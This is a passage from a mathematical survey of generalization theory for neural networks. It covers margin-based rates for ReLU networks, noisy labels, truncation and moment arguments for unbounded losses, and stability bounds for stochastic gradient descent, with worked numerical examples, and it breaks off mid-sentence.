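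2. Training stays close to it. At every step, $\|W_t - \bar W\|_F^2 \le C$, and the training losses along the run add up to at most $C/\eta$.
3. No neuron moves far. One step moves a neuron by at most $\eta/\sqrt m$ times the average slope of the loss. For the logistic loss the slope is at most the loss, so adding up the steps gives a total of at most $C/\sqrt m$ for each neuron.
4. Few neurons switch on or off. A neuron can switch on an input only if its starting weighted sum is within $C/\sqrt m$ of zero. On all other inputs, its output changes linearly with its weights, and the calculation for linear functions gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{C/n}$. The remaining pairs of neurons and inputs are a fraction $q$ of all pairs, and a crude estimate for them gives $C\sqrt{q/n}$. Since $q$ is about $C/\sqrt m$, a width of $C^4$ makes this part of order $\sqrt{C/n}$ too.
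5. The faster theorem applies with $r$ of order $C/n$. With $\eta T = n$, the average training loss is also at most $C/n$.

The average test loss over the run is therefore of order $1/(\gamma^2 n)$, up to logarithms, with high probability. The improvement over Ji and Telgarsky comes from step 4, which uses the total distance the weights move. If we know only that each of $m$ neurons moved by at most $C/\sqrt m$, the total distance could be as large as $C$. But training moves the weights only a distance of order $\sqrt C$.

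Ji and Telgarsky had already obtained this dependence on $\gamma$ and $n$ for a single pass in which every step uses a fresh example. Lei and colleagues obtain it for gradient descent that reuses one fixed dataset, which is closer to how people train networks. The bound of Lei and colleagues also covers only the average over the run.

The width must be of order $1/\gamma^8$ times powers of $\ln n$, the same form as Ji and Telgarsky's condition, and the constants are again enormous. With a margin of 1/2 (the largest possible), a step size of 1, and 10,000 examples, the explicit condition requires about $3 \times 10^{14}$ neurons.

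In the distribution of Wei and colleagues, two of $d$ coordinates determine the label. The margin is of order $1/d$, so the bound becomes $d^2/n$. The required number of examples is still of order $d^2$, as for the kernel, so the fast rate does not remove the disadvantage of staying near the starting weights.

### Deep ReLU networks

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks with $k$ hidden layers. If the gradient features of all layers at initialization separate the classes with margin $\gamma$, the test loss averaged over the training run is of order $k^6/(\gamma^2 n)$, up to logarithmic factors.

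The proof again tracks the distance from gradient descent to a nearby reference network, but a change in one layer now alters the inputs of every later layer. Li and colleagues first show that the output is still nearly linear in the weights close to the start. Each step then increases the squared distance to the reference network by at most $3\eta L_S(\bar W)$ minus $\eta$ times the current training loss.

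To bound the complexity, they write the change in the network's output as a sum over layers. Each term is the product of the change in that layer's weights, the layer's input at initialization, and a matrix for the layers above it. They bound these matrices directly, which gives a complexity of order $k^2\sqrt{F/n}$, where $F$ plays the role of $C$. An earlier analysis multiplied the spectral norms of all the layers, which produced a factor exponential in the depth and a factor of $\sqrt m$.

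The theorem also requires an upper bound on the loss over all inputs. Li and colleagues place a fine grid of points on the sphere, bound the network's output at each grid point, and use the nearest grid point to handle every other input. The number of grid points can be exponential in $k$, but the bound depends only on its logarithm.

The bound still grows quickly with depth because of the factor $k^6$, which is 64 times larger for two hidden layers than for one and a million times larger for ten. The bound therefore cannot explain why deeper networks often do better. The width condition is less settled than the rate. The conference version requires a width of about $k^{16}d/\gamma^8$, up to logarithms. Another version of the theorem adds a factor of $n^3$ and leaves open whether a polylogarithmic width is enough for deep networks.

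Li and colleagues tested the rate on two-layer networks with 128 neurons, trained for 500 steps on the distribution of Wei and colleagues. The test error was about $0.15\,d^2/n$, both when they varied $n$ with $d = 6$ and when they varied $d$ with $n = 64$. The scaling agrees with the theory even though the width is far below what the theory requires. But the problem is tiny, with only 64 different inputs for $d = 6$, so a training set of 64 examples contains about 63% of them.

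### Fitting noisy labels

These results all assume that some network near the starting point has a very small loss. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that the inputs cannot predict, a network can still reach zero training loss, but every predictor has an average squared test error of at least $\sigma^2$. The gap for such a network is therefore at least $\sigma^2$ at every sample size. Since the faster theorem bounds this gap by $r$ times constants and logarithms, $r$ cannot fall like $1/n$, and the squared norm of the fitted network has to grow almost in proportion to $n$.

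*Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) works this out precisely for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. In high dimensions, under suitable conditions on the inputs, the smallest squared norm that fits all $n$ noisy labels is about $\sigma^2 n/\ell^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\ell$ is the average length of an input. The squared complexity is this norm times $\ell^2/n$, so the sample size cancels and leaves about $\sigma^2$. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\ell \approx 1$, the squared norm is about 2,500 for 10,000 labels and 250,000 for a million, but the squared complexity is about 0.25 in both cases.

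A bound of $\sigma^2$ would still be excellent, because no predictor can do better. A bound of 200,000 times $\sigma^2$, times $\ln^3 n$, is useless, and this is roughly what the 2010 theorem gives. Zhou and colleagues reduce the hidden factor to exactly 1 for Gaussian linear regression. Up to lower-order terms, every linear function in the class satisfies

$$L_D \le \left(\sqrt{L_S} + \mathfrak{R}\right)^2,$$

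where $\mathfrak{R}$ is now the average complexity over random inputs and no longer the worst case. At zero training loss this gives $\sigma^2$, the best possible test loss.

They also simulated a case with 600 examples, about 12,000 dimensions and noise variance 0.5, and varied the strength of a penalty on the squared norm. The bound stayed close to the true test loss throughout. As the penalty weakened, the training loss fell and the norm grew, but the test loss barely changed once the norm exceeded that of the true weights.

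Fitting noise is harmless only for some input distributions. The simulation's inputs have a single strong direction, which carries the signal, and thousands of weak ones, in which the fitted weights can absorb the noise with little effect on the test loss. If all directions are equally strong and there are twice as many dimensions as examples, the test loss of the smallest-norm fit tends to $\tfrac12\|w^*\|^2 + 2\sigma^2$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector. With $\|w^*\| = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ this is 1.0, not much better than the 1.25 from always predicting zero.

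Nobody has proved a bound with a hidden factor of 1 for trained two-layer ReLU networks in this generality. The network results above degrade in a similar way. For random labels, Ji and Telgarsky's limit on the margin makes $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ at least 20 at every sample size. If only some labels are noisy, the reference network may have a training loss of 0.1, and $C$ in the proof of Lei and colleagues is then at least $0.3\,\eta T$, or 3,000 for $\eta T = n = 10{,}000$. Its fourth power, which sets the width, is about $10^{14}$ and grows like $n^4$. The resulting bound is also a multiple of the reference network's loss, not that loss plus a small term.

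Stopping early avoids fitting the noise. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, a different team from the one that studied linear regression, analyse the squared loss with noisy labels. They bound how far the test loss exceeds the best possible one. This excess is of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+c)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel and $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel is. Gradient descent reaches this rate after about $n^{1/(2\beta+c)}$ steps. For $\beta = c = 1$, the excess falls like $n^{-2/3}$, and 10,000 examples call for roughly 22 steps, times a constant.

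For these values the required width grows like $n^2$, because the proof keeps the network's training close to gradient descent on the kernel. The activation must be smooth and bounded, like the sigmoid. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in the sample size, depth and input dimension.

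## Losses that have no upper bound

Suppose a network has zero loss on every input except one rare kind, which occurs with probability 1/100,000 and has a loss of 1,000,000. Its test loss is 10. A training set of 10,000 examples misses the rare input with probability $(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$, and the training loss is then zero. This can happen even when the network is chosen before the data is drawn, so overfitting is not the cause. The same gap can occur at any sample size $n$ if the rare input has probability $1/(10n)$ and loss $100n$.

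The Rademacher theorem for bounded losses still holds here with $b = 1{,}000{,}000$, but its confidence term is about 40,700. Only this term depends on $b$, because symmetrisation and contraction do not use $b$. The training loss averaged over all samples is still 10, since one sample in ten contains the rare input and has a training loss of at least 100. But the bound has to hold for nearly every sample, and most samples have a training loss of zero. The error rate does not have this problem, because the rare input adds at most 0.00001 to it.

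The squared and logistic losses have no upper bound. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, point out that the only convex function bounded everywhere is a constant. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines, and a tangent with non-zero slope goes to infinity in one direction. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang add that some papers ignore the problem or assume an upper bound. Better options exist, but each has a drawback.

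### A ceiling from the weights and the inputs

The loss has no upper bound over all possible outputs, but a given class of networks may produce only a limited range of outputs. In a two-layer ReLU network, neuron $r$ contributes at most $|v_r|\,\|w_r\|\,\|x\|$ to the output in absolute value, so the output's absolute value is at most the path norm $\kappa$ times the length of the input. With path norm 5 and inputs of length at most 1, the outputs lie between $-5$ and $5$, and the logistic loss is at most $\ln(1+e^5) \approx 5.01$.

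For one network fixed in advance and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's margin then rises from 0.012 to about 0.06. The Rademacher theorem has larger constants, so its confidence term is 0.20. Its complexity term is also 0.20, so the test logistic loss is at most the training loss plus 0.40. For comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69.

The bound is larger for the squared loss. With labels between $-1$ and 1, the loss is at most $\tfrac12(\kappa+1)^2 = 18$ and its steepest slope is $\kappa + 1 = 6$. The bound's two terms become 0.73 and 1.2, while always predicting zero gives a loss of at most 0.5.

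In a wide network, the path norm can also be much larger than the outputs. The random starting weights described earlier have a path norm of about 820 at a width of 262,144, but the neurons' contributions mostly cancel, so the output on any input of length 1 is at most a few units. If the output weights stay fixed, training changes the output on such an input by at most $\kappa_0$, the path norm of the distance from initialisation. A ceiling based on the starting outputs plus $\kappa_0$ can therefore be far lower than one based on the path norm.

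*Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* uses a similar idea for linear predictors. It bounds the difference between a predictor's loss and a reference predictor's loss, and uses the range of this difference in the confidence term. For the squared loss, if inputs and labels have size at most 1, the reference vector has length 1, and the weights are within distance 1 of it, then the difference is at most 3, although the loss itself can reach 4.5.

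This approach requires bounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, but much of the theory of trained networks assumes Gaussian inputs, which are not. The upper bound on the loss must also hold for the worst possible input, even if no similar input ever occurs.

### Clipping the loss

For classification, we can replace the logistic loss $\ell$ by $\min(\ell, \ln 2)/\ln 2$. This clipped loss equals 1 on every wrong answer and never exceeds 1, so its average is at least the error rate. Its slope is at most $0.5/\ln 2 \approx 0.72$, because only correct answers have a non-zero slope. It is also at most $1.44$ times the logistic loss, so the bounded theorem gives

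$$\text{test error} \le 1.44\,L_S + 1.44\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $L_S$ is the ordinary training logistic loss. With path norm 5, inputs of length 1 and 10,000 examples, the last two terms add up to 0.19. The ramp loss works in the same way. No ceiling on the outputs is necessary, and the inputs can have any length as long as the complexity on the sample is small.

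The conclusion covers only the error rate, not the quality of the network's predicted probabilities. If a network gives the true label an output of $-20$, for example, it assigns that label a probability of about two in a billion. The logistic loss is then 20, but the clipped loss is the same as for an ordinary mistake.

Regression has no error rate that we could bound instead of the loss, but if all the labels lie in a known interval, we can clip the network's outputs to that interval, as E and colleagues did. Clipping never increases the loss, because it moves any output outside the interval closer to every possible label. The guarantee then holds for the clipped network, which we can use in place of the original. This method doesn't work when the labels are unbounded, for example when they are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise.

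### Truncation inside the proof

A proof can also cap the loss temporarily and then bound what the cap removed. For a threshold $\tau$, write $(\ell - \tau)_+$ for the amount by which the loss exceeds $\tau$, or zero if it does not. Then

$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}\min(\ell, \tau) + \mathbb{E}\,(\ell-\tau)_+.$$

The bounded theorem covers the first part. The tails of the input distribution have to control the second.

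The loss is the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, the labels $y$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and the inputs $x$ have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The class $F_\kappa$ contains the two-layer ReLU networks with path norm at most $\kappa$.

**The capped part.** The capped loss lies between 0 and $\tau$. Its slope is at most $\sqrt{2\tau}$, because the slope of the squared loss is the prediction error, and the loss passes the cap once that error exceeds $\sqrt{2\tau}$. Since capping never raises the training loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class satisfies

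$$\mathbb{E}\min(\ell,\tau) \le L_S(f) + 2\sqrt{2\tau}\;\mathfrak{R}_S(F_\kappa) + 3\tau\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

**The excess.** Let $u_r$ be the direction of neuron $r$'s weight vector. The size of the output is at most $\sum_r |v_r|\,\|w_r\|\,|u_r^\top x|$, which is at most a weighted average of the numbers $\kappa|u_r^\top x|$. The excess is at most $\big(\tfrac12(|f(x)|+1)^2-\tau\big)_+$, which is a convex and increasing function of $|f(x)|$. The value of such a function at an average is at most the average of its values. Each $u_r^\top x$ is a standard Gaussian number, whatever the direction $u_r$, so

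$$\mathbb{E}\,(\ell-\tau)_+ \le \mathbb{E}\big(\tfrac12(\kappa|g|+1)^2-\tau\big)_+, \qquad g \text{ standard Gaussian}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the width or the input dimension. The inequality holds for every network in the class, including the trained one.

**The threshold.** Set $\tau = \tfrac12(\kappa s + 1)^2$. The excess is then non-zero only if $|g| > s$, and integrating the Gaussian tail shows that its average is at most

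$$\frac{2e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\kappa^2}{s}+\frac{\kappa}{s^2}\right).$$

Choosing $s = \sqrt{2\ln n}$ makes $e^{-s^2/2}$ equal to $1/n$, and the excess is at most $(\kappa^2+\kappa)/n$. Altogether,

$$L_D \le L_S + 2(\kappa s+1)\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F_\kappa) + \frac32(\kappa s+1)^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{\kappa^2+\kappa}{n}.$$

A Gaussian input has length about $\sqrt d$, so the complexity is about $2\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$. Up to constants, it takes $\kappa^4 d\ln n/\epsilon^2$ examples to bring the complexity term down to $\epsilon$, and $\kappa^4\ln^2 n\,\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ to do the same for the confidence term. The factors of $\ln n$ come from truncation.

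For path norm 5, 100 input dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$, the terms are as follows.

| Examples | Threshold $\tau$ | Complexity term | Confidence term | Excess above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 252 | 45 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 372 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.000004 |
| 100,000,000 | 491 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.00000003 |

The threshold hardly grows with the number of examples, but it starts high. Even with 100 million examples, the terms add up to 0.83, which is worse than the 0.5 guaranteed by always predicting zero. The excess is much smaller than it needs to be, so a lower threshold gives a better bound. At the same sample size, lowering the threshold to $s = 3$ raises the excess to 0.08 but reduces the total to 0.45. Theorists usually choose the larger threshold because it keeps the excess from affecting the rate.

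This argument rules out the rare input in the opening example. With path norm 5, a loss of 1,000,000 requires some neuron to have $|u_r^\top x| > 282$, which has probability below $e^{-39{,}000}$ for each neuron. Without tails this light, truncation fails. In the opening example, capping the loss at 252 lowers the test loss from 10 to 0.003, so nearly all of it lies above the cap.

### Truncation in proofs about trained networks

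Allen-Zhu and colleagues need truncation even though their inputs have length 1. They train the hidden weights of a wide two-layer ReLU network with stochastic gradient descent, and prove that its test loss comes within $\epsilon$ of the best that a class of smaller networks with smooth activations can achieve. For any given input, the network's output at random initialization is small with high probability, because the neurons' contributions nearly cancel. But the cancellation can fail for some inputs, so a bound that holds for every input would be much larger.

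The proof first finds a number $b$ that the loss on any given example exceeds only with tiny probability. By a union bound over the $n$ training examples, capping the loss at $b$ leaves the training loss unchanged with high probability. The bounded theorem then limits the capped test loss. Removing the cap adds little to the test loss, because the loss never exceeds some polynomial in the width $m$, and it exceeds $b$ with probability of order $e^{-c\ln^2 m}$, which shrinks faster than any polynomial grows. For $m = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1$, this probability is about $10^{-37}$. Even if the loss could reach $m^5 = 10^{20}$, removing the cap would add only about $10^{-17}$ to the test loss.

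The ceiling still affects the sample size. Here $b$ grows like $1/\epsilon$, so making $b/\sqrt n$ smaller than $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ examples. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 10,000 times as many examples, compared with 100 times at a rate of $1/\epsilon^2$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues write that a more complicated argument restores the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate, but omit it. For three-layer networks, they add an explicit penalty on the weights and use the resulting limits on the norms to bound the complexity.

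*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) also works with a risk capped at a threshold $\tau$. The capped squared loss again changes at a rate of at most $\sqrt{2\tau}$, and the paper's complexity bound is proportional to $\tau$.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies a problem where both the inputs and the labels are unbounded. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the labels are a polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on only $r$ directions of the input, plus noise of size $\varsigma$. Kernel methods need about $d^p$ examples for this task.

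Training has two stages:

1. The hidden weights take one large gradient step. The network's starting output is zero, so the gradient for neuron $j$ is proportional to the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training inputs that activate it. In expectation, this average is approximately $Hw_j/\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target polynomial. Since $H$ involves only the relevant directions, the step turns each neuron towards them. Weight decay in the same step removes the old weights.
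2. The biases (constants added inside each neuron) receive new random values, and gradient descent with weight decay trains only the output weights.

The first stage works only if the sample average is close to its expectation for all possible neurons at once. A polynomial of Gaussian inputs is unbounded, so Damian and colleagues cap it at $R = (C\iota)^{p/2}$, where $C$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a constant times $\ln(nmd)$. With high probability no training example exceeds the cap, so capping leaves the sample average unchanged, and it changes the expectation by at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The capped terms have Gaussian-like tails of scale $R$, and a union bound over a fine grid of directions shows that the average is within a constant times $\sqrt{d\,\iota^{p+1}/n}$ of its expectation for every neuron. The cap adds a factor of $\iota^p$ to the required sample size, and the union bound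 adds another factor of $\iota$.

The signal $Hw_j$ has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so the sample must be larger than $d^2$, times these logarithms and factors for $r$ and for how unevenly $H$ treats the relevant directions. With such a sample, and if $H$ covers all the relevant directions, the final network's average absolute error exceeds $\varsigma$ by at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,r^p}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{r^p}{m}} + \frac{1}{n^{1/4}}\right)$$

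with probability at least 0.99, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and we have again left out the factor for the unevenness of $H$.

Training uses the squared loss, but the guarantee is for the absolute loss, whose slope has magnitude 1, so the complexity term carries no factor $\sqrt{2\tau}$. Switching losses also worsens the dependence on $n$. The bound on the squared training loss has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error, which turns $1/\sqrt n$ into $1/n^{1/4}$. The first term has a factor $d$ because the second stage reuses the data that shaped the hidden weights. Damian and colleagues remove this factor by using fresh data for the second stage.

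The logarithms can outweigh the gain over kernels. For $d = 100$ and $p = 4$, kernels need about $10^8$ examples, while $d^2$ is only 10,000. But with a million examples and 1,000 neurons, $\ln(nmd)$ is about 25, and its fifth power is about 10 million. If all other constants are 1, the theorem therefore requires more examples than kernels do, and its advantage appears only in higher dimensions.

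Experiments suggest that most of these logarithms are artifacts of the proof. Damian and colleagues trained networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons in 10 dimensions on a target that depends on one direction and combines quadratic and fourth-degree parts in equal shares. Their method brought the excess squared loss close to zero even with 100 neurons. The kernel methods learned only the quadratic part and stayed at a loss of 1/2.

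### Assuming only a finite moment

Some losses have tails so heavy that the part removed by truncation is too large to ignore, and even their variance may be infinite. An upper bound on the test loss fails only when the training loss is too far below the test loss. If the loss is never negative, a single extreme example cannot cause this, because it can only raise the training loss.

For one network fixed in advance, this leads to a short proof. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[\ell^p] \le M_p$ for some $p$ between 1 (exclusive) and 2. For every $u \ge 0$, $e^{-u} \le 1 - u + u^p/p$. Setting $u = \beta\ell$ for some $\beta > 0$ and averaging gives

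$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\beta \ell} \le 1 - \beta L_D + \frac{\beta^p M_p}{p} \le \exp\left(-\beta L_D + \frac{\beta^p M_p}{p}\right).$$

The examples are independent, so the same bound holds $n$ times over for their sum. Markov's inequality and the best choice of $\beta$ then show that the training loss falls short of the test loss by $t$ or more with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{n\,t^{p/(p-1)}}{M_p^{1/(p-1)}}\right).$$

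Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extended this from averages to general functions of independent variables. McDiarmid's inequality requires a fixed bound on how much the function can change when one variable is replaced. Their version restricts only increases, which may be unbounded as long as their $p$-th moment is finite given any values of the other variables.

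The largest gap $\Phi(S)$ in a class meets this condition. Replacing a training example can increase the gap of a given network by at most $1/n$ times the loss that the old example had contributed. If every network in the class satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\ell^p] \le M_p$, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them satisfy

$$L_D \le L_S + 2\,\mathfrak{R}(\ell\circ F) + M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p},$$

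where $\mathfrak{R}(\ell\circ F)$ is the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses. The theorem covers countable classes and requires this complexity to be finite. An earlier 2026 result by Aminian covered only finite lists of candidates.

The rate depends strongly on $p$. For $p = 2$, the confidence term is $\sqrt{2M_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. This is 0.024 for $M_2 = 1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, only twice Hoeffding's margin for a loss with ceiling 1. For $p = 1.5$, the term is 0.097, and halving it takes 8 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for $p = 2$. For $p = 1.1$, it is 0.59, and halving it takes 2,048 times as many.

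For light tails, the improvement over truncation can be large. In the example with Gaussian inputs, path norm 5 and the squared loss, the same averaging argument over neurons gives $M_2 \le 710$. The confidence term at 10,000 examples then has no factor of $\ln n$ and equals 0.65, compared with 10 under truncation.

The complexity term is harder to bound because the slope of the squared loss has no limit over the class. Contraction still works one example at a time, with slope $\kappa\|x_i\| + 1$ on example $i$. In 100 dimensions this slope is about 51, and truncation reduces it to 22 for 10,000 examples. The logistic loss does not have this problem because its slope never exceeds 1. For the same networks and inputs, the logistic loss has a confidence term of 0.14.

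A moment condition also has to come from outside the data. In the opening example, all 10,000 training losses are zero about nine times out of ten, and every moment estimated from them is then zero. If we are instead given the true second moment, $M_2 = 10^{-5}\cdot 10^{12} = 10^7$, the confidence term is 77, which is far below 40,700 and about eight times the true test loss of 10. The term falls to 45 for $p = 1.5$ and 17 for $p = 1.1$. As $p$ approaches 1, the bound approaches 10, but only because $M_1$ is the test loss itself, so the assumption already supplies the quantity we want to bound.

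## Stability-based bounds: replacing one training example

Stability-based bounds depend on how much the trained network changes when we replace one training example. We write $A(S)$ for the weights that a training procedure returns on the sample $S$, and $\ell(w; z)$ for the loss of the network with weights $w$ on the example $z$.

### Uniform stability and the exchange proof

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted it to procedures that make random choices, such as stochastic gradient descent. A procedure is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every two samples $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in one example, and for every example $z$,

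$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

The expectation is over only the procedure's random choices, while the two samples and $z$ are worst-case. A procedure that ignores its data has $\epsilon = 0$, and the lookup table has $\epsilon = 1$ for the zero-one loss.

The expected gap is at most $\epsilon$. To prove this, draw a fresh example $z_i'$ for each training example $z_i$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. The fresh example played no part in training on $S$, so the expected test loss of $A(S)$ equals $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S); z_i')$. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them leaves this expectation unchanged and turns it into $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i)$. Averaging over $i$ and subtracting the expected training loss gives

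$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_D - L_S] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i) - \ell(A(S); z_i)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

The expected gap therefore equals the average increase in the loss on a training example when that example is replaced with another before training. The proof does not use a function class, an upper bound on the loss, or the number of weights.

This is consistent with the previous section's example of a rare input with a loss of 1,000,000. A network fixed in advance has stability zero, and its expected gap is also zero, even though its test loss exceeds its training loss by 10 on nine samples out of ten. On the remaining samples, the training loss is large enough to bring the average gap to zero.

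### Stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss

Hardt and colleagues bounded $\epsilon$ for stochastic gradient descent. They assume that each example's loss is a convex function of the weights, that it changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, and that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times that change. A linear predictor with the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1 meets these conditions with $L = 1$ and $\beta = 1/4$. A two-layer network with a trained hidden layer violates the convexity condition, even if the loss is convex in the network's output.

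Suppose we run the procedure on $S$ and on $S'$ from the same starting weights, and both runs pick the same position in the sample at every step. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the two weight vectors after $t$ steps.

- With probability $1 - 1/n$, the runs draw an example that the two samples share. If the step size $\eta$ is at most $2/\beta$, the distance does not grow.
- With probability $1/n$, they draw the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\eta L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta L$.

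The claim about shared examples follows from a standard property of convex smooth functions. If $u$ is the difference between the two weight vectors and $g$ the difference between their gradients, then $u^\top g \ge \|g\|^2/\beta$. After the step, the squared distance is

$$\|u - \eta g\|^2 = \|u\|^2 - 2\eta\, u^\top g + \eta^2\|g\|^2 \le \|u\|^2 - \eta\Big(\frac{2}{\beta} - \eta\Big)\|g\|^2 \le \|u\|^2.$$

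The expected distance therefore grows by at most $2\eta_t L/n$ at step $t$. Summing over $T$ steps, and multiplying by $L$ to get from weights to losses, gives

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $L = 1$ and a constant step size of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 after one pass over the data, whatever the sample size. After ten passes it is 2, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

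A better analysis under the same assumptions could reduce this bound by at most a factor of two. Let each example be a fair random sign $z$, and let the loss be $-zw$ for a single weight $w$ that starts at zero. Replacing a $+1$ with a $-1$ changes the final weight by $2\eta T/n$ on average, so the stability equals the bound. The expected test loss is zero and the expected training loss is $-\eta T/n$, so the expected gap is $\eta T/n$, half the bound. With step size 0.1, this gap is 0.1 after one pass and 1 after ten passes.

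For the bound to shrink as the sample size grows, the step size must shrink too. Smaller steps slow down training, so the step size has to balance the two effects. Hardt and colleagues show that averaging the weights along the run halves the stability bound to about $\eta T L^2/n$. By a classical result, the training loss of the averaged weights is within $D^2/(2\eta T) + \eta L^2/2$ of the minimum, where $D$ is the distance from the start to the minimiser. For $D = L = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the best step size for one pass is about 0.006, and the expected test loss is then within 0.017 of the best possible. A hundred passes with a much smaller step size lower this bound to 0.014. For a single pass, the argument based on measuring the loss on each example before training on it gives a bound of 0.01, but it fails once training reuses examples, while the stability argument still applies.

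With a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights, each step with a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\mu$. Differences from earlier steps therefore fade, and the stability is at most $2L^2/(\mu n)$ however long training lasts. $L$ must include the gradient of the penalty, which Hardt and colleagues keep bounded by projecting the weights back into a ball after each step. For the linear predictor above, with $\mu = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.026. The penalty cancels out of the gap because it is the same in the training and the test loss.

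### When the loss is not convex

On a non-convex loss, even steps on shared examples can push the two runs apart. If the runs are on opposite sides of a local maximum, gradient descent moves them away from each other. Smoothness limits the growth of their distance to a factor of $1 + \eta\beta$ per step, but these factors multiply. With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, a hundred steps can increase the distance nearly 14,000-fold.

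Hardt and colleagues exploit the fact that the runs are identical until they first draw the replaced example. The probability that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the stability is therefore at most $t_0/n$ plus $L$ times the expected final distance between runs that were still identical at step $t_0$. If the step sizes also decay at least as fast as $c/t$, then by the time the runs separate the steps are small, and the total growth is at most about $(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$ instead of exponential in $T$. The best choice of $t_0$ gives

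$$\epsilon \le \frac{q+1}{q\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^{q}\big)^{1/(q+1)}, \qquad q = \beta c.$$

For $L = \beta = c = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.089 after ten, and it reaches 1 only after about 1,250 passes. But it is very sensitive to the smoothness constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, it is already 0.51 after one pass.

The step size also decays much faster than most practitioners would choose. With $c = 1$, the first 100,000 step sizes sum to about 12, compared with 10,000 for a constant step size of 0.1. Training with this schedule may stall long before the training loss is small, in which case the gap between test and training loss is small only because the network has learned little.

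Some common training methods improve the bound. Weight decay of strength $\mu$ replaces $\beta$ by $\beta - \mu$, gradient clipping caps $L$, and dropout, which randomly sets part of each gradient to zero, multiplies $L$ by a factor below 1. At usual strengths, such as $\mu = 0.0005$, weight decay has a negligible effect when the smoothness constant $\beta$ is 1 or more.

In full-batch gradient descent, the two runs differ from the first step because every step uses every example. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, in which training time $t$ corresponds to the step size times the number of steps. They bound the distance between the two weight vectors by $2L/(\gamma n)$ if the training loss is strongly convex with constant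 $\gamma$, by $2Lt/n$ if it is convex, and by $\frac{2L}{\beta n}(e^{\beta t} - 1)$ otherwise. With $L = \beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, these bounds are $0.002$, $0.0002t$ and $0.0002(e^t - 1)$, respectively.

| Training time | Steps of size 0.1 | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | about $10^{39}$ |

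To avoid the exponential, Chen and colleagues use stability only as an intermediate step and then apply the Rademacher theorem. Their starting point is an exact identity. Under gradient flow, the loss on any example $z$ changes at a rate equal to minus the average inner product between its gradient and the gradients of the training examples. Adding this up over the run gives

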